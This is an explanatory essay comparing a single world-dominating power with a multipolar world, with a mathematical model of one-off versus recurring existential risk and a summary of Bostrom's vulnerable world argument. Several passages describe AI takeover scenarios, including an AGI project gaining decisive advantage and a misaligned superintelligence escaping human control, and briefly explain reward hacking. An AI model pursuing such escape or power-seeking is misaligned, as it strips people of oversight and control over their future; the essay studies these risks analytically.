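# One Permanent Power or Many Rivals: Irreversible Loss Against Recurring Catastrophe in a World with Advanced AI

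## What a singleton is, and what it is compared with

A singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the highest level and can defeat any challenge to its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, borrowing it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Writers on the long-run future of humanity use it to ask, in general form, the old political question of whether the world would be safer under one supreme power or several. One power could end war and arms races, but if it turned out to be bad, people might never be able to replace it. Several powers can restrain and learn from each other, but they risk war and accidents for as long as they coexist. The question has become more pressing because some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could allow a single country, company or machine to gain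 such supremacy.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not specify how the agency came to power or whether it rules well, and Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons. The definition does not require permanence either. An agency that can defeat every threat today might lose that ability later, and Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

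### Singletons without a government

Bostrom says that a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, one whose intellect far exceeds any human's, if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another of his examples is a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who held them as a single agency. A self-enforcing moral code could have the same effect. If the code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can tell who does not, outsiders benefit from joining, and eventually everybody does. If the code is also detailed enough to steer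 the whole of world society towards common goals, the result is a singleton.

World government is therefore only one kind of singleton. According to the entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent. In Bostrom's account, all the examples can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would like to stop but none dares to quit on its own.

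A singleton does not have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue very different goals under one authority. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it, and might even cultivate diversity among them. But the *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted largely to AI risk, also allows for a singleton that obliterates the civilisation it takes over. The term is so broad that it makes little sense to be for or against singletons in general. A case for or against them has to rest on how likely good ones are relative to bad ones, and on how good or bad they would be.

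### Rivals, advantages and states of no return

A multipolar world is one in which several powers, human, artificial or mixed, coexist and none can permanently overrule the others. The present system of states is an example. Scholars of international relations call it anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler, not general disorder. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes a version with superintelligent machines in which treaties or other outside pressures keep every agent from gaining supremacy, but a shift in power or an act of terrorism could still let one do so. He distinguishes this from an "ecosystem" of interdependent machines, in which limits on performance rule out a singleton altogether. A multipolar world of the first kind can become a singleton at any later date, but it is much less clear whether a singleton can turn back into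 a multipolar world.

A lead large enough to let one party create a singleton is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi's stricter definition requires the holder to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder be able to secure the outcomes it prefers indefinitely. On any of these definitions, the holder could create a singleton but could also decline to use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would decline.

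Misaligned AI means an AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and would reject. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how this could happen without malice. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system's good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of its goal, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour there but could lead to different behaviour in use. Such a system could do enormous harm without hostility, like the engineer in a comparison they quote from Stephen Hawking, who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but has nothing against ants. A misaligned AI might rule alone or be one power among several, so misalignment is a danger on both sides of the comparison.

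An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might meet the second condition even if it killed no one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, lists unipolar order, multipolar order and existential catastrophe as separate outcomes, and defines the last as humanity being "destroyed or disempowered". These categories are convenient for sorting scenarios, but they overlap, because a singleton can itself be an existential catastrophe and a multipolar world can end in one.

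In social science, lock-in describes choices that become difficult to reverse once people have built routines and investments around them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of the track. A country can still change its railway gauge if it is willing to pay. In the debate about the long-run future, the word has a much stronger meaning, and a civilisation is locked in when it has entered a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, since it would have no competitors and could rely on AI supporters who stayed loyal.

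### Three hard cases

*A hegemon that rivals could still overthrow.* The United States around 2000 was far stronger than any other country, and people often describe those years as a "unipolar moment". It was not a singleton, because other states kept the means to threaten its supremacy, nuclear weapons above all. It is harder to say whether the United States was a singleton in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Commenters on Grace (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, disagreed. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

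No experiment can settle the dispute over 1945, but it shows that the test is what rivals could do, whatever they choose to do, and that observers may be unable to tell the result at the time. If rivals could bring down a hegemon, the world is still multipolar, however unequal, though it may not remain so. Takahashi points out that a lead gained by luck can become decisive if its holder uses it to acquire more technology or resources before the others catch up.

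*Two AI powers under an unbreakable treaty.* Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments, which they have never been able to do reliably. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which leading nations stay roughly equal until they sign a treaty that prevents any nation from ever taking over a large part of the others. Superintelligent systems whose obedience has been verified enforce the treaty. The essay classifies this outcome as multipolar. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code suggests that it could be a singleton, since there too enforced rules take the place of a ruler. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he also discusses unification by treaty as a way for a multipolar world to form a singleton.

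The answer seems to depend on what the treaty covers. If it only forbids conquest, no agency controls the major features of the world, and the world remains multipolar. If it also sets up a procedure for deciding new questions about weapons, territory or resources, and the parties cannot escape the decisions, then the treaty body is a singleton with two members. Even the narrow treaty is unbreakable, so it creates lock-in without a singleton. Two powers could permanently bind themselves to a bad division of the world without either being supreme.

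*A world government with independent space colonies.* Bostrom explicitly excludes a government of the whole Earth if independent colonies or alien civilisations lie within its reach. The test is causal contact, so several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A colony that depended on Earth for its air and spare parts would presumably not count as independent, and a world government that controlled all access to space could prevent independent colonies from forming. If it failed to, it would stop being a singleton, even without a war or a change of law on Earth. Takahashi notes that the speed of light limits how quickly an agent spread out in space can respond to events, which makes supremacy over a large volume harder to keep than supremacy over a planet.

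### How an AI project could become a world government

In 2005, Bostrom's main historical evidence for a coming singleton was the slow growth of human societies from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then into alliances and international institutions. He also mentioned a faster route, in which a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology creates a decisive lead. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, describe in some detail how the AI route might unfold. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most intellectual work.

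The argument starts from the assumption that developers can align such a system. Whoever builds it first must decide what to align it to, and the most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including over unclear cases and later changes to the rules. By default, the board therefore controls this system and its successors. AI systems then speed up the research that produces better AI systems, causing an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and unless other actors check the project quickly, it pulls far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine the project automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising an army, disarming other military powers without bloodshed and stopping anyone else from building a rival system. It would then determine what happens next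 in the world, including whether it ever hands power back.

How far this goes depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it can happen inside the project without outside suppliers. It also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its own state can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it. No higher authority can do this to a state, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until they received a copy of the system. A consortium of governments would be the hardest for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more military power and might contain the whole supply chain.

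MacAskill and Hadshar nonetheless prefer a consortium, because its members can check each other. In their simplified model, each national leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four countries would have to act together, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. That calculation holds only if each leader's chance of trying is independent of the others'. Ebenezer Dukakis, in a reply to the note, doubted that it would be, because voters in democracies might begin to treat national elections as contests over global government, and the separate countries would merge into one polity with a single point of failure.

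The note describes its scenario as speculative and itself as work in progress. The scenario's weakest step is the decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that very advanced AI might well defeat an opponent equipped with today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. Patell and Guest add that the leader would have to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. These are good reasons to doubt the scenario, but they do not rule it out. States may act on the fear of it regardless, and Patell and Guest warn that governments that expect a rival to gain such an advantage may be tempted into preventive war.

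The alignment assumption matters just as much, because without it the same steps lead to a different ruler. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could move international relations from anarchy to hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control might be at the top instead.

### Better or worse, as distinct from likely

Much of the literature is about whether a singleton will form. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, and he thought it more likely true than not. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critical essay, traces the AI version of the hypothesis to the assumption that a machine could redesign itself and expand its own hardware in a runaway process. Whether a singleton would be better than the alternative is a separate question, since someone can expect one to form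 and still dread it. Likelihood does affect how dangerous it would be to try to create or prevent one. Bostrom grants that forcing a singleton on powerful opponents could be dangerous, and that in some situations trying to prevent one could be too.

According to the essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), if a single AI wins, the whole future depends on whether that AI is aligned. The outcome is good if it is, and somewhere between extinction and vast suffering if it is not. Most of the danger falls at one moment. In a multipolar world no single moment decides everything, so the danger never quite ends, and a year of peace does not rule out war the next year. The question is when one bet on a permanent order is better or worse than an open-ended series of dangers.

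## Adding up a one-off risk and a recurring risk

A single bet on a permanent order and an open-ended series of dangers add up differently. The usual terms, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are step risk and state risk, or more plainly, one-off risk and recurring risk. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends when the transition is complete. Its size usually depends little on how long the transition takes, just as crossing a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger. A state risk comes from a condition and grows for as long as the condition lasts, like the risk to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. Asteroid strikes are a state risk for the whole species, and so, in Bostrom's view, is the danger of a great war in a world without a common authority. The creation of superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if it happened quickly, because the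 danger would depend mostly on how well people had prepared.

Founding a singleton is mainly a one-off risk, and keeping a multipolar world is mainly a recurring one. But a multipolar world can also face one-off risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider dangers that come from developing new technologies, where each experiment carries some chance of catastrophe however quickly it follows the last. A multipolar world that kept running such experiments would face a series of one-off risks, which over centuries would add up much as a recurring risk does. It could escape these risks by giving up the experiments, but it could not escape the risk of war that way, because armed rivals can fight without inventing anything.

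The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* argues that most existential risk probably comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks and human activity causes far more risk than nature does. That inference is weaker than it looks, since war between great powers is man-made but also recurring. The balance between one-off and recurring risks matters because a world that faced only one-off risks would have little use for a singleton once it had survived them.

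McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs the two kinds of risk to decide whether humanity should delay superintelligence. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. But each year of delay also exposes humanity to another year of other dangers. Natural catastrophes add only about 0.0001 per cent a year, so if they were the only other danger, delay would clearly reduce the total risk. It would no longer do so once the other dangers together exceeded about 1 per cent a year. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. The comparison also rests on the strong assumption that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate all further risks.

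### How a small yearly hazard accumulates

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an unrecoverable catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, which is very close to e^(−ht) when h is small. At 0.1 per cent a year, the world has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years, roughly the time since people began to farm.

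| Hazard per year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under a constant hazard, the chance of survival depends only on the hazard multiplied by time, so a world ten times safer lasts ten times longer on average. Over a long enough period, even a very small constant hazard makes catastrophe almost certain. Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that for humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting another billion years, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. Recurring risk also reduces the expected number of future lives. Ten billion lives per century for ten thousand centuries would total 10¹⁴ lives, but if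 each century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the expected number is only 4 × 10¹⁰, or four centuries' worth.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers, not estimates. A multipolar world yields a constant value v_M each year until an unrecoverable catastrophe, with hazard rate h, reduces its value to nothing. Future value also counts for less at a discount rate d, which can stand for the chance that the future ends for unrelated reasons. The value to expect from a year t years from now is v_M × e^(−(d + h)t), and adding up all future years gives the worth of the multipolar world:

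W_M = v_M / (d + h)

The hazard adds to the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the same result for a constant extinction risk, in a model where families and societies decide how much to consume now and how much later. If the population is stable and people have no other reason to discount the future, the discount rate equals the extinction risk.

A singleton has a residual hazard k, the yearly chance that something destroys its world despite its supremacy. Its founders do not know what kind they will get. With probability p it is good and yields v_G a year, and with probability 1 − p it is bad and yields v_B, which is negative if life under it is worse than nothing. The singleton is worth:

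W_S = (p × v_G + (1 − p) × v_B) / (d + k)

The singleton is the better choice when W_S is greater than W_M. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of a good singleton at which the gamble is worth taking:

p = (R × v_M − v_B) / (v_G − v_B), where R = (d + k) / (d + h)

R is the expected length of the multipolar future, after discounting, as a fraction of the singleton's.

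Suppose that a good singleton is exactly as good per year as a multipolar world (v_G = v_M = 1), that a bad one is worth nothing (v_B = 0), and that a singleton is perfectly secure (k = 0). Let h be 0.1 per cent and d 0.01 per cent. The multipolar world is then worth 1/0.0011, or about 909 good years, and a good singleton is worth 1/0.0001, or 10,000 good years. The break-even p is 909/10,000, about 9 per cent. On these numbers it would be reasonable to accept a gamble with a nine in ten chance of a permanently worthless world. The model gives this result, absurd as it sounds, because the multipolar world also loses, in expectation, ten elevenths of the 10,000 years, only more slowly.

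Nearly all of the singleton's advantage comes from permanence. If it removed the hazard for one century and then gave way to a multipolar world again, the future would be worth about 1,000 good years instead of 909. Removing the hazard permanently would multiply the 909 by eleven. Thorstad doubts that people alive today can do much about risks many centuries away, and he criticises estimates of the value of reducing risk that assume they can. The argument for a singleton depends on that assumption, because it needs k to stay low for thousands of years. Ending the present arms race would not be enough. If h were 0.2 per cent and k 0.1 per cent, so that the singleton removed only half the danger, the break-even p would be about 52 per cent. If k were as high as h, even a singleton that was certain to be good would be no improvement.

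Growiec and Prettner find that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to sacrifice for it. They call this a paradox. The same thing happens here with dangers that a singleton could not remove, which shorten both futures and raise the break-even p. Dangers that a singleton could remove lower the break-even p, because they shorten only the multipolar future.

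The answer also depends heavily on how bad a bad singleton is. With h, k and d unchanged, the break-even p rises from 9 to about 55 per cent if a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good (v_B = −1), and to about 92 per cent if each year under it cancels ten good years (v_B = −10). Someone who fears a stagnant world government and someone who fears an everlasting torture state can therefore agree about every risk and still disagree about whether to take the gamble.

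This part of the result depends on a comparison that may be unfair. In the model, a catastrophe in the multipolar world is as bad as extinction, while a bad singleton is worse than extinction. But a multipolar world could also end in conquest by a permanent tyranny. If every catastrophe that ended it led to a state as bad as the bad singleton, the break-even p would go back to 9 per cent, however bad that state was. The threshold rises because a failed singleton might be worse than the typical failure of a multipolar world.

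### What the model leaves out

**Hazards that rise or fall.** The model's most consequential assumption is that h is constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate change as technology advances. The chance of surviving for ever is then e^(−X), where X is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, so it is above zero only if X is finite. Roughly, the world has to keep getting safer, and quickly enough. Suppose that the multipolar hazard still starts at 0.1 per cent a year but halves every century. X is then about 0.14, the chance of surviving for ever is about 87 per cent, and the break-even p rises from 9 to 87 per cent even if a bad singleton is merely worthless. People living through the first century could hardly tell whether the hazard was falling or constant, because their chance of surviving that century would be 93 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in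 the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard might fall because new technologies can solve problems that older ones created, and because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Their revised version (2025) adds that if any risky technology already exists, stopping technological growth is not safe either, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. The argument from wealth is less help in a multipolar world because it relies on a planner who sets one safety policy for everybody. Rival powers have no such planner, and each may prefer to leave that sacrifice to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also concede Thorstad's complaint that people who say the present danger is temporary have mostly asserted this with little defence.

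Hazards could also rise. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If the multipolar hazard started at 0.1 per cent and gained another 0.1 percentage points each century, the break-even p would fall to about 3 per cent. In another version the hazard levels off at a ceiling, and the simple formula would be about right for the distant future with that ceiling as h. A mistake about the trend can therefore move the threshold much further up than down, because a falling hazard can raise it from 9 per cent almost to 100 per cent, while a rising one can only lower it towards zero.

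Uncertainty about h raises the break-even p, as a falling hazard does. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that h is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is zero. Putting the average, 0.09 per cent, into the formula gives a break-even p of 10 per cent. The correct method is to average the worth of the two possible futures, which gives 18 per cent, because the small chance of a very long multipolar future accounts for more than half of the expected worth. Any estimate of h, such as those for war and accidents among rival powers, should therefore include a range as well as a central value.

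The hazard rate h covers only permanent losses. A war that kills millions but from which civilisation rebuilds instead lowers v_M, the average value per year, and counting every such war in h would make the multipolar world look much worse than it is. Bad singletons may not be permanent either, which greatly affects the break-even p. If a bad singleton had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of collapsing back into a multipolar world, the break-even p would fall from 55 to about 10 per cent for v_B = −1, and from 92 to about 50 per cent for v_B = −10.

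The model leaves out the chance that a good singleton turns bad, because k covers only its destruction. Suppose that a good singleton has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of turning permanently bad. If a bad one is worth nothing, the break-even p doubles to 18 per cent. If a bad one is as bad as a good one is good, no p is high enough, because even a singleton that was certain to be good at the start would have an expected value of zero. A singleton therefore carries a recurring risk as well as the one-off risk at its founding. An annual chance of 0.01 per cent is not obviously too pessimistic for an institution that has to last for tens of thousands of years.

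**Later formation of a singleton.** A multipolar world may later become a singleton. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a dangerous period with a constant yearly chance of ending, and the same method can represent this change. Suppose the multipolar world has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a singleton. If the later singleton would be exactly as likely to be good as one founded today, the break-even p does not change, but the difference in value between founding a singleton now and not doing so shrinks to about a tenth of what it was.

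It makes more difference if the odds of a good singleton change with time. If a later singleton would have an even chance of being good, one founded today would need a chance of about 46 per cent to be worth founding now, again counting a bad singleton as worthless. People who expect to learn more before choosing might reasonably hope for better odds later. The odds could also get worse. Bostrom points out that a war with weapons of mass destruction might hasten the creation of a singleton, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. A government founded in the aftermath by whoever still had an army might not be a good one. If the later singleton had only one chance in twenty of being good, the threshold today would be about 5 per cent.

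**Constant value.** The model also assumes that each year has the same value for ever. Growiec and Prettner allow the population to grow, and when every life counts equally, the population growth rate is subtracted from the discount rate. Thorstad thinks current demographic projections support a shrinking population, which would raise the discount rate instead. If the population trend were the same under both arrangements, growth would change the break-even p as a lower d would, and decline would change it as a higher d would. The figure of 0.01 per cent for d is debatable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is nearly ninety times smaller.

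**Danger in the transition.** W_S measures the worth of a singleton that already exists, but someone has to create it, possibly against armed opposition. If the attempt has a chance q of destroying the world, W_S must be multiplied by 1 − q. If a bad singleton is worth nothing (v_B = 0), a q of 10 per cent raises the break-even p from 9 to 10 per cent, and a q of 50 per cent raises it to 18 per cent. Above a q of about 91 per cent, the attempt would not be worthwhile even if the singleton were certain to be good. If v_B = −1, a q of 50 per cent raises the break-even p only from 55 to 59 per cent, because the risk of a bad singleton already accounts for most of it.

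Those figures assume that the attempt either succeeds or ends everything, but it might also fail and leave the rivals alive and more hostile. If it failed this way half the time, and each such failure doubled the multipolar hazard, the break-even p would be about 13 per cent. Any danger from efforts to stop a singleton from forming, such as preventive war, reduces W_M and so lowers the threshold.

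## Bostrom's case that only a singleton can make the future safe

In the break-even model, a large gamble on a singleton makes sense only if rival powers face a danger that they cannot remove and a single power can. Nick Bostrom has given the best-known reasons for believing both. He developed them over fifteen years, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), *What is a Singleton?*, *Superintelligence* (2014) and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and none of these works contains the whole argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

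1. Some of the gravest dangers come from incentives, so sensible and well-informed parties can still ruin one another.
2. If invention continues, some new technology may make a disaster of this kind, or one caused by a few malicious people, almost certain.
3. Only very effective policing and global governance would protect against most such technologies.
4. Only a singleton could provide that protection reliably.
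5. A good singleton, once secure, could expect an enormous future.

Bostrom argues at length that the dangers are real and that governance should be stronger. He says much less to show that this governance must be a singleton, and he never concludes that the world should build one.

### Four problems that rivals may be unable to solve

A coordination problem arises when each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Bostrom lists four such problems that may have no solution as long as the world has many independent agencies at its top level.

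Arms races are the most familiar example. They can end in extinction, and they are expensive even if they never lead to war. Bostrom puts the cost of nuclear arms during the Cold War at 9.3 trillion dollars for the United States alone, in 2018 prices. Both superpowers understood the danger and could have reduced it by giving up most of their warheads, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom blames the lack of any authority that could enforce a treaty and compel the parties to compromise.

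A similar race could begin in space. Colonists who spent most of the resources they captured on reaching the next star would outrun colonists who stayed to use them, so nearly all the resources would go toward speed. Bostrom relies here on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts this result if there is no singleton.

Bostrom lists extreme inequality because one state, group or person might make a technological breakthrough and use it to seize enormous resources or harm everyone else. He admits that the winner might then form a singleton anyway, but argues that a singleton founded before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is a reason to prefer the earlier singleton to the later one, and it would do little to persuade someone who expects no party to gain such a lead.

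The fourth problem is evolution. Whatever reproduces fastest becomes common, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect this to favour what people value. *The Future of Human Evolution* imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that devoted everything to work and copying would multiply faster than minds that spent some of their time on friendship, art or play, and might eventually replace them. Anyone who held on to these pleasures alone would lose ground. A singleton could change which traits are favoured, for instance through taxes and subsidies, and Bostrom argues that under certain conditions global control of this kind is the only remedy. The conditions are demanding, since copying has to take few resources, competition has to be severe, and the things people value have to be a real handicap.

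The hazard rate h does not represent the space race and the evolutionary drift well, because neither might cause a catastrophe in any particular year. They would instead lower v_M, the value of a year in the multipolar world, perhaps until little was left. The case that rivals face sudden ruin rests mainly on arms races and on Bostrom's 2019 argument.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines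 that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the method would have leaked or other scientists would have rediscovered it, and many cities would have been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have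 a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. Easy nuclear bombs are a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. Whether a technology creates this vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much it can destroy. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people today. Some such people have certainly existed. In *ASI existential risk*,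 a talk on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. According to a historian he quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause devastating harm. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. In the later Cold War, both superpowers had missile submarines that were hard to find, so each could expect retaliation if it attacked. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted. He thinks a race to build superintelligence could create similar incentives if a leading developer had to choose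 between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many weak actors each add a little harm. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, emissions might cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C, but each driver and factory would have the same reasons to emit as now.

Type-0 is bad luck. Even perfectly coordinated parties would go ahead with the technology, because they would not know that it was deadly. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a chain reaction, turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists give this a negligible chance, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

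### Why he turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom first considers other remedies. One is to stop technological development altogether, which would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. That would itself be an existential catastrophe under the classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), which lists permanent stagnation alongside human extinction.

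Reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help less than it seems. Nobody knows whether it would take one of them or thousands to devastate civilisation with a future technology. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving their number, which is only about a third of an order of magnitude, removes perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Secrecy works only temporarily at best, because others can rediscover what someone has hidden. Limits on materials are useless if the ingredients are everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

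The two remaining remedies are policing and global governance. Bostrom says that if mass destruction became easy, states would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But policing at home would not stop a state from launching a safe first strike, and it might make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, send inspectors, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

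Some dangers call for both policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom also thinks that waiting for a clear warning is risky, because international agreements can take decades and the warning might come only hours or days before the disaster. He concludes that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue research.

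*Superintelligence* defines a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability at which a singleton that was patient and careful about existential risk could take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from the reading group on the book, this threshold appears to be low, and current human intelligence would suffice. The resources within reach could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. On this view, humanity already has enough ability and lacks only unity and patience. But the threshold applies only to a wise singleton, and getting one is the hard part.

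### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom writes that the main risk in creating a singleton is that it might be a bad one. States can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A singleton would lack pressures such as competition and emigration, which limit the damage a bad state can do, although a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it as a safeguard. Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy, and the drawbacks might outweigh the gains from coordination.

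Bostrom repeats the warning fourteen years later. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters nowhere to hide. Even a system that nobody switched on would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis, and that cryptography could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used the data. He says he has hardly discussed the drawbacks, partly because they are already well known, and he offers no judgment on the overall balance.

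Bostrom also regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore supports surveillance and global governance only to the extent that it is probable.

### Would control of one domain be enough?

Bostrom's 2019 argument calls for a narrower form of governance than a singleton. It has to prevent great-power wars, races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst cases of shared neglect. Bostrom says it need not make states cooperate on many other issues, whereas his definition of a singleton includes control over taxation and territory. In principle, a body with authority over only a few weapons would be enough.

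A body set up only to control weapons might in practice become a singleton. It would have to overrule the strongest state on a matter that state considered vital to its survival, and if it also held the only nuclear arsenal, little except its charter would keep it from controlling more than weapons. States could avoid this by enforcing the weapons rules jointly with their own forces. That works if they can detect cheating in time to defeat the cheat together, but fails if the cheat can win within days, as in a first strike safe from retaliation. Whether safety requires a singleton therefore depends on how quickly and secretly someone could use the most dangerous technologies to win, which nobody can know for technologies that do not exist yet.

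Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. A few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff, and governments could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers and funders could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He warns that these measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

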